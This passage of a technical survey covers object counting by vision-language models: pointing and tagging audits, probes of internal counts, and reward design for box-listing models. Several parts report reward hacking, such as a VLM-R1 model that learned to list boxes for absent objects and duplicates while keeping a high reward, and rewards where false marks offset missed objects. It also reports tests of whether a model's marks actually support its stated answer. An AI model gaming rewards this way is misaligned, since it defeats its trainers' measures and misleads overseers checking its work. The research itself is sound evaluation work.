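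The backward slip leaves one duplicate, which an overseer can find by comparing points. The forward slip leaves four omissions, but every listed point is still on a real object. Haputhanthri and colleagues caused these slips on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-VL on images with up to 10 objects and tested it on images with 11 to 15. The version that pointed first still counted well, while the accuracy of direct answers fell to 0%. The Trento models that answered directly scored above 0% on larger counts, but pointing had the same advantage in both experiments.

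### Counts inside the model

A model that states the wrong number may still contain the information needed to give the right one. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count the black stones in pictures of Go boards. The training pictures had at most 49 black stones, but the model also learned to count up to 99 characters in text. It counted perfectly up to 49 stones and failed completely above that, often answering 49, 5 or 6, or giving no answer.

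Pang and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes in a model's internal values, to predict whether there was a black stone at each of the 361 places on the board. Counting the places where it predicted a stone gave the right total even for boards with 120 stones, although they had also trained the probe on boards with no more than 49.

The result was similar for Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, on boards with up to 20 stones. Once a board had 15 stones, the model almost never stated the right number, but the total from the probe was off by less than 0.1 on average. The information about the stones remained through at least the first 40 of the model's 64 layers.

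This is weaker than finding the count inside the model, because the probe detects only whether each place has a stone, and the researchers do the adding. It is much like having a program count the points Qwen2.5-VL 7B gives instead of reading the number it states. In both cases the model locates the objects well but then gets the total wrong.

A comparison task gives better evidence that the small model could track quantity to some degree. The model was given a board with 50 to 99 stones and a row of characters, and it correctly classified the number of stones and the number of characters as equal or unequal more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

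In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the total directly from the internal values of four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using images of 1 to 9 objects. Most types of probe recovered the true count with an F1 above 80. Probes for the number the model was about to state relied on different patterns in the same values, so the models encoded the correct count and the stated count in partly separate ways.

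In one small model, the researchers pushed its internal values away from the pattern for the stated number and towards the pattern for the true one. On one set of drawings, this raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%, while pushing in a random direction didn't help. The patterns therefore influence the answer. But the researchers needed to know the true count to choose the direction, so an overseer could not correct a count this way.

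El-Shangiti and colleagues also built a detector that uses the model's internal values to predict whether an answer is wrong. When it predicted an error, they told the model that its answer was wrong and asked again. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average and by 15.6 in the best case. In that case, asking again about every image worked just as well, so the detector saved computing time but didn't improve the result. The detector was more useful for the smallest model, because asking again every time often made its answers worse.

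An overseer with access to a model's internal values could use such an alarm to decide which counts to check first, but it wouldn't show them where the mistake was. To help find omissions, a probe like the one for the Go boards could, in principle, list places that seem to hold an object but have no mark. It might work less well on photographs because, unlike the Go stones, the objects in them don't fit exactly into the squares that the model processes.

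### Marks from a separate detector

The marks can come from a different model than the one that states the count. In *GroundCount* (2026), Chen, Shao and colleagues ran an ordinary object detector on each image and added its boxes to the question as text. The text gave each object's type and number, a rough position and the detector's confidence, as in `person 2 upper-center: 0.93`.

The questions were yes-or-no, such as whether there were two bowls in the picture, so guessing would be right about half the time. The small model Ovis2.5-2B answered 74.7% correctly without the list of boxes and 81.3% with it. The detector alone scored 72.8%, so the model was not simply copying from the list. Three other models gained between 6.2 and 7.5 percentage points, while InternVL3.5-1B lost 1.5.

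The picture with the bowls shows how a list can help with a missed object. One bowl partly covered the other, and without the list Qwen3-VL-2B went back and forth in its reasoning about whether there was a second bowl and never reached an answer. When the list gave two bowls and their positions, the model compared it with the image and answered correctly. It used both the list and the image, whereas the Trento models did not use the image once they had the coordinates.

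But wrong boxes also affected the answers. When Chen and colleagues lowered the minimum confidence for a listed box from 0.5 to 0.3, more false boxes got through. Accuracy fell in all five models, by 1.3 to 16.9 percentage points. Ovis2.5-2B dropped to about 66%, below the 74.7% it had reached without boxes.

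## CountAgent: nine models' marks checked against the true positions

The Trento team checked points only on computer drawings, and only from models it had trained to point. Jia and colleagues also checked marks on photographs, and they tested nine models without training them further. Their program, CountAgent, lets a model mark the objects in an image with numbered tags and then compares the tags with the true positions.

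### How a model counts with tags

The model gets an image and the name of the objects to count. Each of its replies must end with one of five commands:

- *Tag* draws a red dot at every position the model gives, with a numbered box beside it.
- *Crop* returns an enlarged view of part of the image, with the tags still visible.
- *Erase* greys out objects that the model has already counted.
- *Grid* lays lines over the image, labelled from 0 to 1,000.
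- *Answer* gives the count and ends the session.

None of these tools can recognise an object, so the model must choose the position of every tag itself. After each tag command, the program sends back the tagged image with a message telling the model to check that each tag is on a different object and that no object lacks a tag. The model can then add missing tags, use another tool or answer, with a limit of six tool calls in all. It can't delete individual tags, but it can clear them all and start again.

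In one of the study's success stories, Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the logs in a photograph that shows 46. Asked for just a number, it answered 32. When it tagged the logs, over three rounds, it answered 46. Of its 46 tags, 44 were on-target, one was a duplicate and one was a phantom, and two logs had no tag. The total was correct because the two extra tags offset the two missed logs.

Jia and colleagues compared this procedure with several others. In one, the model gave only a number. In another, it reasoned step by step in words. In a third, it listed coordinates without seeing them drawn, as the Trento models did.

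### The images and their reference points

The 682 images come from three sources:

- 302 are pictures of dots, which the team generated. Most have 1 to 60 dots, and 30 have 80 to 200.
- 200 are photographs with 8 to 80 objects from a dataset called FSC-147.
- 180 are photographs with 2 to 10 objects from PixMo-Count, the test that Ai2 built for Molmo.

PixMo-Count has no reference points for its test images, so it can show only whether a total is right. The audit of the tags uses the dots and FSC-147.

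*Learning To Count Everything* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FSC-147 to test whether software can count kinds of objects it wasn't trained on. It contains 6,135 photographs of 147 kinds of objects, with an average of 56 objects per photograph. The 1,190 test photographs show 29 kinds that don't appear in the training set. Annotators put a dot at the approximate centre of each object unless at least 90% of it was hidden. If a photograph showed several kinds of objects, they marked only one kind.

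The team mostly left out photographs with too much hidden for a person to count accurately, and preferred objects that looked alike. A model that misses many objects in FSC-147 is therefore failing on fairly easy photographs.

The reference dataset also has faults. *Learning to Count Anything* (2022) found 159 images that appear 334 times in it, and pairs of categories so similar that the choice between them is arbitrary. A corrected version, FSC-133, has 5,898 images in 133 categories.

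Owusu and Sheshappanavar report that FSC-147 is still the standard test for counting arbitrary objects. The best systems given three example boxes were off by an average of 22.08 objects per image in 2021 and 6.43 in 2026. The best system given only the object's name was off by 12.41. Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by only 3.1 in CountAgent's sample when it gave just a number, but no image in that sample has more than 80 objects, while some in the full dataset have thousands.

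### From distances to four outcomes

The audit of one image has four steps.

1. Measure the distance from every tag to every true position.
2. Set the threshold for the image: half the median distance from an object to its nearest neighbour, but at least 15 pixels.
3. Pair tags with objects, one to one, so that the total distance is as small as possible. No pair may be farther apart than the threshold.
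4. Sort the tags and objects into the four outcomes. An unpaired tag within the threshold of an object is a duplicate, because that object must already have a tag. If no object is that close, the tag is a phantom.

Suppose four sheep, A to D, stand in a row at 100, 180, 260 and 400 pixels from the left edge of a picture. Their nearest neighbours are 80, 80, 80 and 140 pixels away. The median is 80, so the threshold is 40. A model puts tags on the same line at 105, 175, 215 and 330 pixels.

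Tag 1 is 5 pixels from sheep A, and tag 2 is 5 pixels from sheep B, so both are on-target. Tag 3 is 35 pixels from B and 45 from C. C is too far away to match, and B already has a tag, so tag 3 is a duplicate. Tag 4 is 70 pixels from both C and D, so it is a phantom. C and D are omissions. The total of four tags matches the number of sheep, but only two of the tags are right.

The result for tag 3 depends on the threshold:

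| Threshold | Tag 3 | On-target | Duplicates | Phantoms | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | phantom | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 pixels | duplicate of B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 pixels | on-target for C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 60 pixels, tag 3 is still closer to B than to C. But tag 2 is much closer to B, so the pairing with the smallest total distance matches tag 2 to B and tag 3 to C.

Jia and colleagues repeated their audit with thresholds 0.75 and 1.5 times the original. Between the narrowest and widest thresholds, duplicates for xAI's Grok 4.5 rose from 2.4 to 32.9 per 100 objects, and phantoms fell from 125.4 to 57.1. Gemini 3.7 Flash's numbers changed much less. The broad difference between models that point well and models that point badly remained at all three thresholds.

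The threshold can be very loose when objects are far apart. On evenly spaced arrays of nine or more dots, the tags from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini that counted as on target were a median of 40 pixels from the centre of their dot. The dots have a radius of 14 pixels, so most of those tags were on blank background, and a person looking at a crop would call them phantoms.

### Missed objects and stray tags

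The table gives the results when tagging was the models' only tool. It pools the dot arrays of up to 60 dots with the FSC-147 photographs. Pointing error is the typical distance between an on-target tag and its object, in thousandths of the image's shorter side. The other columns give errors per 100 objects.

| Model | Pointing error | Omissions | Duplicates | Phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
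| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.1 | 27.6 | 3.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7 | 22.1 | 1.4 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | 46.6 | 10.6 | 45.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.4 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 100.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 34.1 | 69.1 | 2.9 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 79.4 | 2.2 | 31.9 |

On an image 768 pixels high, the pointing error of Gemini 3.7 Flash is about one pixel and that of GPT-5 mini about 31.

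For every 100 objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash placed about 99 tags, a nearly correct total that hides its 14.5 omissions.

In the photographs, models that could point well failed mainly by leaving objects out. On FSC-147 alone, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 38.1 omissions, 24.8 phantoms and 4.4 duplicates per 100 objects, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 28.7 omissions and 1.8 duplicates. Children also skip objects more often than they count them twice.

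This is the worst pattern for an overseer who checks only the marks. Some objects count as omitted because their tags fell just outside the threshold. But Gemini 3.7 Flash still had 11.0 omissions per 100 objects at the widest threshold, so misplaced tags explain only some of them.

Grok 4.5 placed about one phantom for every real object. Qwen3-VL-32B also produced many phantoms, although its on-target tags were fairly precise. It sometimes kept adding coordinates long after it should have stopped. On the full set of 272 dot arrays, tagging raised its share of exactly correct counts from 60.7% to 68.0%, but these runaway sequences raised its average error from 1.6 to 17.5 dots. An overseer can easily spot such sequences, and further training reduced a similar fault in Rex-Omni.

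Dividing the image into parts reduced omissions. In one version, the program cut each image into four overlapping tiles, asked the model for the points in each tile and merged the lists. Flash-Lite's omissions fell from 27.6 to 17.1 per 100 objects, but its duplicates rose from 3.9 to 10.7 and its phantoms from 21.2 to 25.6.

On FSC-147, only 3% of the totals from the tiles were exactly right, because the model marked objects on tile borders twice and marked nonexistent objects in empty tiles. Someone who plans to check every mark might still prefer the tiles, because extra marks are easier to find than missed objects.

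### Tags seldom improved the count

Tagging made little difference to how often the models gave the right total. On the FSC-147 photographs, Qwen3-VL-32B improved the most, from 25% to 32%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash dropped from 52% to 45%. The comparison used only 100 photographs, so chance could explain either change.

On PixMo-Count, where no photograph has more than ten objects, four of the nine models did better with tags. Only Qwen3-VL-32B's improvement, from 65.6% to 78.9%, was clearly larger than chance. On the dots, tagging helped Flash-Lite, which rose from 36% to 50%, but clearly hurt four other models, including GPT-5 mini, which fell from 48% to 18%.

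Seeing the tags didn't help much either. Listing coordinates without seeing tags gave at least as many correct totals as tagging in 11 of 15 comparisons between the two. Tagging did sometimes produce fewer phantoms. On FSC-147, Flash-Lite had 61.8 phantoms per 100 objects when it listed coordinates and 24.8 when it tagged.

So the main benefit of tagging is the record it leaves. Reasoning in words can give a better total without leaving a record, and it raised Flash-Lite's accuracy on FSC-147 from 23% to 41%. But a model that answers step by step isn't necessarily counting. Jia and colleagues read 30 step-by-step answers from Gemini 3.7 Flash for images with 80 or more dots. In six, the model tallied the dots row by row, and all six totals were exact. In the other 24, it divided the image into regions, estimated the number in each and added the estimates, and only eight of those totals were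 exact.

Collins, Bolton and colleagues (2026), in *SketchVLM*, also had models draw numbered markers on the objects they were counting. Accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.4 for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro gave the right count 94.5% of the time and put 95.9% of its markers in the right place. GPT-5 gave the right count 75.4% of the time but put only 51.0% of its markers in the right place. It showed the same weakness in the Molmo 2 video tests.

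### Secretly removing or adding a tag

A model could estimate the total first and then draw that many tags. To test for this, Jia and colleagues changed the tags while a model was counting. After the model's first tag command, the program removed one on-target tag, renumbered the rest and sent the image back with the usual message. If the model was only drawing tags to match an estimate, its answer should still have been the number of tags it had originally placed.

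The two Gemini models in the test tagged the object again or cleared their tags and started over in at most 3% of trials. They usually reported the number of tags visible at the end, often after noticing the gap. The table shows how often each model did either.

| Model | Dot arrays | FSC-147 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81% | 34% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 22% |
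| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45% | 15% |

Qwen3-VL-8B almost always reported the number of visible tags but seldom detected that one was missing. It behaved much like the models in the Trento study by Alghisi and colleagues, which counted the entries in a shortened list without checking the image. The comparison isn't exact, because the Trento study only shortened the text, while CountAgent sends back a newly drawn image with the question of whether any object lacks a tag.

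These figures probably overstate how well models find their own omissions, because each model had already found the removed object once and only one tag was missing. In an ordinary omission, the model never found the object. Even the best of the four models failed to restore the missing tag in 30% of the photographs.

In other trials, the program correctly tagged an object that the model had missed. Flash-Lite's answer then matched the number of visible tags in 94% of the trials with dots and 87% of those with photographs, and GPT-5 mini's answer did so in 63% and 61%. Gemini 3.7 Flash cleared the tags and started over in about half of the photographs.

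A model that requests an altered image doesn't always depend on it. According to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), several studies have found that training models to use visual tools improves their answers mostly for reasons other than the images the tools return. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a model used the marks to reach its answer unless someone has run a test like this on that model.

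### When the answer differs from the number of tags

In the Trento experiments, totals taken from the coordinates were more accurate than the stated numbers. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, found that when a model's stated count differed from its number of tags, the stated count was closer to the truth in 83% of cases.

Models that point badly account for most of the 83%, because their answers differ from their tags much more often. The figures below cover dots and FSC-147 photographs, each with tags alone and with all the tools.

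| Model | Answer differed from tags | Answer was then closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92 of 924 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 of 300 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89 of 943 | 69% |
| GPT-5 mini | 304 of 903 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 126 of 300 | 87% |
| Grok 4.5 | 138 of 300 | 96% |

The counts that Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated were less accurate than their number of tags about as often as they were more accurate. Grok 4.5's tags were so poor that almost any estimate was more accurate than counting them.

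That largely resolves the conflict with the Trento results. Alghisi and colleagues trained their models to point, and the points stayed accurate for larger counts than the models had learned to state. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.5 were better at estimating a total than at pointing. CountAgent also has no command for deleting a single tag, so a model that notices a phantom tag can leave it out of its answer, but the tag stays on the image.

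An overseer who sees 24 tags and the answer 25 should therefore first check a few crops to see how well the model points. If the tags are on the objects, the two numbers are about equally reliable. If the tags are scattered around the objects, the stated count is probably better, but the overseer can't use the tags to check it.

### Asking a model to check its own tags

After each tag command, the model receives a message with an instruction to check its work. Most models made little use of it. Flash-Lite made a second tag command in only 17.2% of its sessions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 46.7%. In a pilot, Flash-Lite and the program used different coordinate scales, so every tag landed in the wrong place. Flash-Lite was shown the misplaced tags and gave the same coordinates four times.

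Jia and colleagues tested whether the questions helped by replacing them with a message that said only that the tags had been drawn. They used 143 images, about half dots and half FSC-147 photographs. Without the questions, Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 45.5%, a difference of about eight images. Qwen3-VL-32B did about equally well with or without them.

Flash-Lite went back to place more tags less often with the questions (27% of sessions) than without them (38%). When asked whether any object was still untagged, it tended to make a new estimate in words instead of looking again. In 13% of sessions with the questions, compared with 6% without them, it announced more objects than it had tagged. When it did this after being asked to check, the announced count was right only 17% of the time.

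If a model answers such a question by saying it has found two more objects, an overseer should ask it to mark both, because without those marks the new count is just another estimate.

The team also tried making models place one tag at a time and look at the image after each one. On 68 of the dot arrays, this cut Flash-Lite's phantoms from 21.6 to 6.1 per 100 dots, but omissions rose from 14.6 to 43.6 because the model stopped partway through. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the right total for 85.3% of the images but left 67.9% of the dots untagged, so most of the dots it counted had no mark to check. Placing tags one at a time also cost 12 to 15 times as much as placing them in batches.

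### Counting in the opposite order

A correct count doesn't depend on where the counting starts. Jia and colleagues told models to tag the same 68 dot arrays from the top left to the bottom right, and then in the reverse order. They also ran each order twice to see how much the answers varied when the order stayed the same.

| Model | Same total, same order | Same total, opposite order |
|---|---|---|
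| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 13% |

Reversing the order made no real difference to Gemini 3.7 Flash, but it often changed the other models' totals. This is partly because counting backwards is harder, which lowered Flash-Lite's accuracy from 60% to 47%. The team therefore also turned the images upside down, so that a model counting in the normal direction would visit the dots in reverse order. Flash-Lite was as accurate on these as on the original images, but its totals for the two versions agreed only 56% of the time.

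An overseer who can't see the image could test a count by comparing the totals from two orders. If the totals differ, at least one is wrong, but matching totals could still be wrong because the model may have missed the same objects both times.

### Limits of the experiment

Jia and colleagues used low reasoning effort for those of the nine models that had such a setting, and the whole study cost $153. Google's *Agentic vision*, a documentation page for its Gemini Robotics-ER models, recommends a higher setting for counting. The models might therefore count, and perhaps point, better with more reasoning effort.

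When answering without tags, Gemini 3.7 Flash typically produced 480 tokens of hidden reasoning before giving just a number, so these answers were not simple guesses either. It may have counted the objects in that hidden text. For models that reason this way, the study compares a count that an overseer can inspect with one that nobody can see.

There is also less evidence for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and the two Grok models tagged only 150 of the main images that have reference points, while the others tagged 472. The tests with secretly changed tags and those with reversed orders each covered only four models.

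The program shrank every image to at most 1,024 pixels on its longer side. In an aerial photograph 4,000 pixels wide, this would reduce a sheep from 60 pixels long to about 15. The results may not carry over to a system that examines such a photograph at full size.

### Products that draw their own marks

Google has built a similar procedure into its products. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a model that writes and runs code to crop an image or draw on it, then looks at the result before answering. In Doshi's example, a Gemini app user asks how many fingers a hand has, and the model draws a numbered box over each finger. Google reports that running code improves results by 5 to 10% on most vision tests, but that figure isn't specific to counting.

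For crowded images, the CountAgent results don't support Doshi's claim that the drawing ensures the answer rests on "pixel-perfect understanding". Gemini 3.1 Pro was also shown its own numbered tags before it answered, and it still left more than a quarter of the objects in the FSC-147 photographs untagged. Jia and colleagues didn't test Agentic Vision itself, which can write code for many more operations than CountAgent's five commands.

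In September 2026, Google brought a related feature to video. Gemini 3.7 Flash and two other models can use it to count distinct objects across a recording, according to *Gemini now analyzes your videos more accurately, and at a lower cost* (Gangwar, 2026).

Developers can also get the marks themselves. One example in the documentation prompts a Gemini Robotics-ER model to zoom in on a pile of waste, list a box for each compostable item and return the picture with the boxes drawn on it. The model lists five boxes, and an overseer could then check each one in the picture.

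## Rex-Omni and Falcon Perception-HD: repeated and missing boxes in dense scenes

In the CountAgent experiments, Qwen3-VL-32B sometimes kept adding coordinates long after it should have stopped. Two teams have traced this kind of fault to the way models learn to write lists of boxes, and both reduced it sharply with further training. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) introduced Rex-Omni, a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with boxes or points. *Falcon Perception-HD* (Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller model on scenes with hundreds of objects.

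### Why models repeat boxes or stop early

Rex-Omni outputs each box as four numbers from 0 to 999, each a single token, and lists the boxes from left to right. In the first stage of training, which used 22 million examples, the model gets an image and the beginning of the correct list and predicts the next token. Even if the prediction is wrong, training continues from the correct list.

Suppose a picture shows 20 sheep and the model has the correct boxes for the first seven. If it predicts the seventh box again during training, the loss penalizes those tokens, but the model then receives the correct eighth box before predicting the ninth. It never has to continue a list that already contains a duplicate. After training, the duplicate stays in the list and can lead to more duplicates.

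The correct list also fixes the number of boxes, so the model gets little practice deciding when to stop. Jiang and colleagues found that, as a result, it stops too early or keeps repeating the same box with identical or slightly shifted coordinates.

In dense scenes, models also sometimes draw one large box around a whole group. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the same training stage, which scores each token as right or wrong and ignores how far off an edge is. If an edge is at 33, an answer of 32 counts as completely wrong. A box with three edges correct for one sheep and the fourth on the far side of the field has only one wrong token, even though it may enclose a dozen sheep.

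### Rex-Omni before and after reinforcement learning

In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the model writes eight complete answers to each question. A program scores them against the reference boxes, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This stage needed only 66,000 examples.

To see what had changed, Jiang and colleagues looked for answers that repeated the same coordinates at least ten times in a row and had more than twice as many boxes as objects. They deleted the repeated boxes and scored both versions of the model again. The last two columns show how much higher the final model's F1 was than the first-stage model's.

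| Test images | Boxes deleted, first stage | Boxes deleted, final model | Lead in F1 | Lead after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 1.23% | 0.08% | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| LVIS (many rare kinds of object) | 1.38% | 0.06% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| VisDrone (traffic from the air) | 15.3% | 0.1% | 6.0 | −0.2 |

Deleting the repeats removed the entire lead on the aerial photographs, but most of it remained on the other two tests. The definition covers only extreme runs, so these figures exclude cases where a car gets just one extra box.

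Rex-Omni measured the large-box problem on Dense200, its own set of 200 crowded images with an average of 91 objects each. The first-stage model answered 41 of the images (20.5%) with a single box covering more than 95% of the picture. The final model, trained further with reinforcement learning, did so for seven. F1 on Dense200 rose from 59.1 to 78.4. Excluding the large-box answers, it rose from 74.6 to 81.8, so the drop in such answers accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain. An overseer would spot such a box at once but couldn't use it to check the count.

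The model mainly improved at controlling how many boxes it wrote and where it put them. The boxes hardly became more accurate. On COCO images where both versions had found every object, a stricter F1 rose only from 63.0 to 63.5.

Jiang and colleagues had the first-stage model answer each question eight times and used the reference to pick the best answer. On COCO this gave an F1 of 72.6, slightly above the final model's 72.0, so perhaps the first-stage model could already write good answers there but seldom did. On Dense200 it gave 50.6, far below the final model's 78.4. Random sampling may be especially harmful in long lists, because one mistake can make everything after it wrong.

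The counts improved too. In tests where the model also got an example box for each kind of object, its average count error on Dense200 fell from 50.9 to 20.1. On FSC-147, with three example boxes per photograph, the count error fell from 7.8 to 7.0, but the box F1 also dropped, from 87.0 to 86.0.

Rex-Omni also did well with points, scoring 82.5 on Dense200. The first Molmo, which was trained only on examples with 40 or fewer objects, scored 33.1.

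### Deleting overlapping boxes

Since deleting repeats worked so well on the aerial photographs, one might leave the training alone and clean up afterwards. Detection software has long done this with a procedure called non-maximum suppression:

1. Keep the box with the highest confidence.
2. Delete every other box whose intersection over union with it exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.
3. Repeat with the most confident box that remains.

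This works when objects stand apart, but in a crowd it can delete correct boxes. Suppose two people stand one behind the other, each correctly enclosed in a box 60 pixels wide. The boxes have the same height, and one is shifted 15 pixels sideways from the other. They overlap across 45 pixels of width and together span 75, so their intersection over union is 45/75 = 0.6, and the software deletes one of the boxes.

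For two equal-sized boxes side by side, this happens whenever the shift is less than a third of the width. A duplicate shifted sideways by 25 pixels has an overlap of only 35/85 = 0.41, so it stays. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would keep the second person's box but also keep more duplicates.

Models that write boxes as text often give no reliable confidence score for each box, so the software has no good way to choose which box to keep.

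For an overseer, wrongly deleting a box is worse than leaving a duplicate, because it leaves a correctly marked object without a box. Software could flag the overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, and let the overseer look at each pair in a crop.

### Falcon Perception-HD: hundreds of objects

The original Falcon Perception depends on this kind of clean-up. The 0.6-billion-parameter model gives each object's centre, then its size, then its outline. One filter drops objects whose centres are too close to an earlier object's centre, and another deletes overlapping outlines.

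Chaybouti and colleagues produced Falcon Perception-HD by adding a short stage of reinforcement learning. For the dense scenes, they used the original model to outline the objects in 2,500 images, then had people remove duplicates, separate merged objects and add missed ones.

Repetition was measured as the share of outlines that the overlap filter would delete. On a general test called SACO, with the filter for close centres switched off, this share was 36.2% for the original model and 2.1% for the new one. Switching off both filters lowered the original model's score on a version of F1 by 12 points and the new model's by 0.4.

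A comparison supports the idea that the training method causes the repetition. Chaybouti and colleagues gave the original model more next-token training on the same corrected images. Its score on dense scenes improved, but its share of repeated outlines on PBench, a test from the Falcon project, rose from 35.1% to 46.4%. The share after reinforcement learning was 3.2%.

The team also trained a much smaller model to list boxes in aerial photographs. After next-token training, it never ended its list by itself. Reinforcement learning raised its F1 from 21.2 to 60.6. Deleting overlapping boxes added 23 points before reinforcement learning and 0.2 points after it.

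The gains grew with the number of objects. F1 for the outlines rose by 1.5 points on PBench images with at most two objects, and from 55.9 to 77.3 on those with more than 300.

Part of this came from changing how the training treats long answers. The usual formula divides each answer's influence by its length, so at an equal score, each token of an answer that stops early has ten times the influence of a token in an answer ten times as long. This encourages the model to stop early. Chaybouti and colleagues divided by a fixed number instead. Their formula reached 69.8 on images with more than 300 objects, compared with 61.2 for the usual one, but the usual formula did slightly better on images with 50 to 300.

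#### Two tests, two different pictures of Rex-Omni

On the dense part of PBench, which has up to 500 objects per image, Falcon Perception-HD had an F1 of 73.9 for boxes and Rex-Omni had 37.4. On Dense200 the two models scored about the same, at 78.1 and 78.4.

The Rex-Omni team made Dense200 and the Falcon Perception-HD team made PBench, so each benchmark is an outside test only for the other team's model. Rex-Omni's low score on PBench may come from the larger number of objects or from differences in how the two teams chose and labelled their images, and the comparison doesn't separate these. For pictures of about 90 objects, the scores give little reason to prefer either model. For several hundred objects, the evidence favours Falcon Perception-HD, but it comes from that model's developers.

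### How the reward affects the marks

Chaybouti and colleagues scored each answer with a simple formula:

reward = −(omissions + 0.3 × false marks)

False marks are either duplicates or phantoms. The program pairs boxes with objects one to one and accepts a pair if its intersection over union is above 0.5. The penalty is larger for omissions because the model's main fault in dense scenes was marking too few objects. Heavier penalties for false marks didn't work as well.

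Here are three possible answers for a field of 20 sheep:

| Answer | On-target marks | False marks | Omissions | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 3 | 3 | 20 | −3.9 |
| B | 17 | 0 | 3 | 17 | −3.0 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 | −1.5 |

This formula ranks C first and A last, the reverse of the order that a reward for the total alone would give. An overseer who plans to check every mark should also prefer C, because removing its five false marks leaves the correct count.

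The formula also determines how sure the model should be before it marks something. Suppose a pale shape on the hillside may or may not be a sheep, and let *p* be the probability that a box there would match a sheep that has no box yet. Leaving the shape unmarked costs *p* on average. Marking it costs 0.3 × (1 − *p*). So marking pays when

0.3 × (1 − *p*) < *p*

0.3 < 1.3 × *p*

*p* > 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.23

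A box therefore lowers the expected penalty whenever it is more than about 23% likely to be right. If 100 shapes each have a 25% chance of being an unmarked sheep, boxing all of them gives an average penalty of 75 × 0.3 = 22.5, compared with 25 for boxing none, even though three quarters of the boxes would be wrong on average. A second box on the same sheep never lowers the penalty, because it cannot match anything new.

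This threshold is derived from the formula, not measured. Chaybouti and colleagues didn't report how likely a box had to be before the trained model wrote it. On dense PBench images, the model's average number of outlines fell from 182 before reinforcement learning to 156 after it, presumably because the model repeated itself less.

Rex-Omni's reward is a version of F1. An extra box raises an ordinary F1 score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so the threshold rises with the score, from 20% at an F1 of 0.4 to 40% at 0.8. Chaybouti and colleagues also tried F1 and found no consistent improvement over their simpler formula.

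#### Rewards that leave room for errors

Some developers reward the count itself. *CrowdCue* (Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, CrowdVLM-R1, which learned partly from a "fuzzy" reward for its count. If a reward depends only on the total, marking an object that isn't there raises the score when it offsets a missed object. The model may also stop giving marks altogether under such a reward, as happened in the experiment by Zeng, Nair and Lei.

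Rewarding the boxes doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model to box several kinds of object named in a question, some of which weren't in the picture. Their first reward was mean average precision, a standard detection score. The scoring software skipped any kind of object missing from the picture, so those boxes didn't lower the reward. The model learned to list boxes for every kind of object in the question, and its answers became much longer. It also produced many duplicates and still got a high reward.

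When the model gave too many boxes, Shen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by the true number of boxes divided by the predicted number. A model that gave 30 boxes for 20 sheep would lose a third of the reward. Compared with the first reward, this raised precision on everyday photographs from 46.0 to 67.3 and recall from 33.3 to 43.8. Models of three sizes improved more in precision than in recall over their untrained versions. Shen and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the models less likely to add boxes, which can lower recall somewhat.

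The reward in *VideoSeg-R1* (2025), a system for outlining objects in video, has a different weakness: it penalizes wrong boxes only when there are more boxes than objects. Each correctly matched box adds 1 divided by the number of objects or the number of boxes, whichever is larger. A model that has found 17 of 20 sheep could add three wrong boxes and still score 17/20, and its total would then be right. A separate reward discourages repeated boxes, but it wouldn't penalize boxes on three different rocks.

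Falcon Perception-HD also had a problem with absent objects. The model first writes whether the object is in the picture, but its reinforcement learning used only pictures that contained the object. In an early version, this training kept strengthening the answer "found". A correlation score for telling presence from absence fell from 59.6 to 38.8, while the average F1 rose from 67.0 to 73.3, so F1 alone would not have revealed the problem. Chaybouti and colleagues excluded the decision about presence from the reinforcement learning, and the correlation score rose to 62.2.

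### Limits on the number of marks

Some models cannot mark more than a fixed number of objects. SAM 3, Meta's model for outlining every object that matches a phrase, has 200 slots by default, each for one object. It fills all the slots at once instead of listing objects one at a time. Its training matches each object to a single slot, so it has little trouble with duplicates.

If a field holds 260 sheep, however, SAM 3 must miss at least 60, so its recall cannot exceed 77% even if every outline is perfect. An overseer should therefore distrust a total close to 200. Cutting the picture into tiles avoids the limit, but an animal on a border may be marked twice, as happened in CountAgent.

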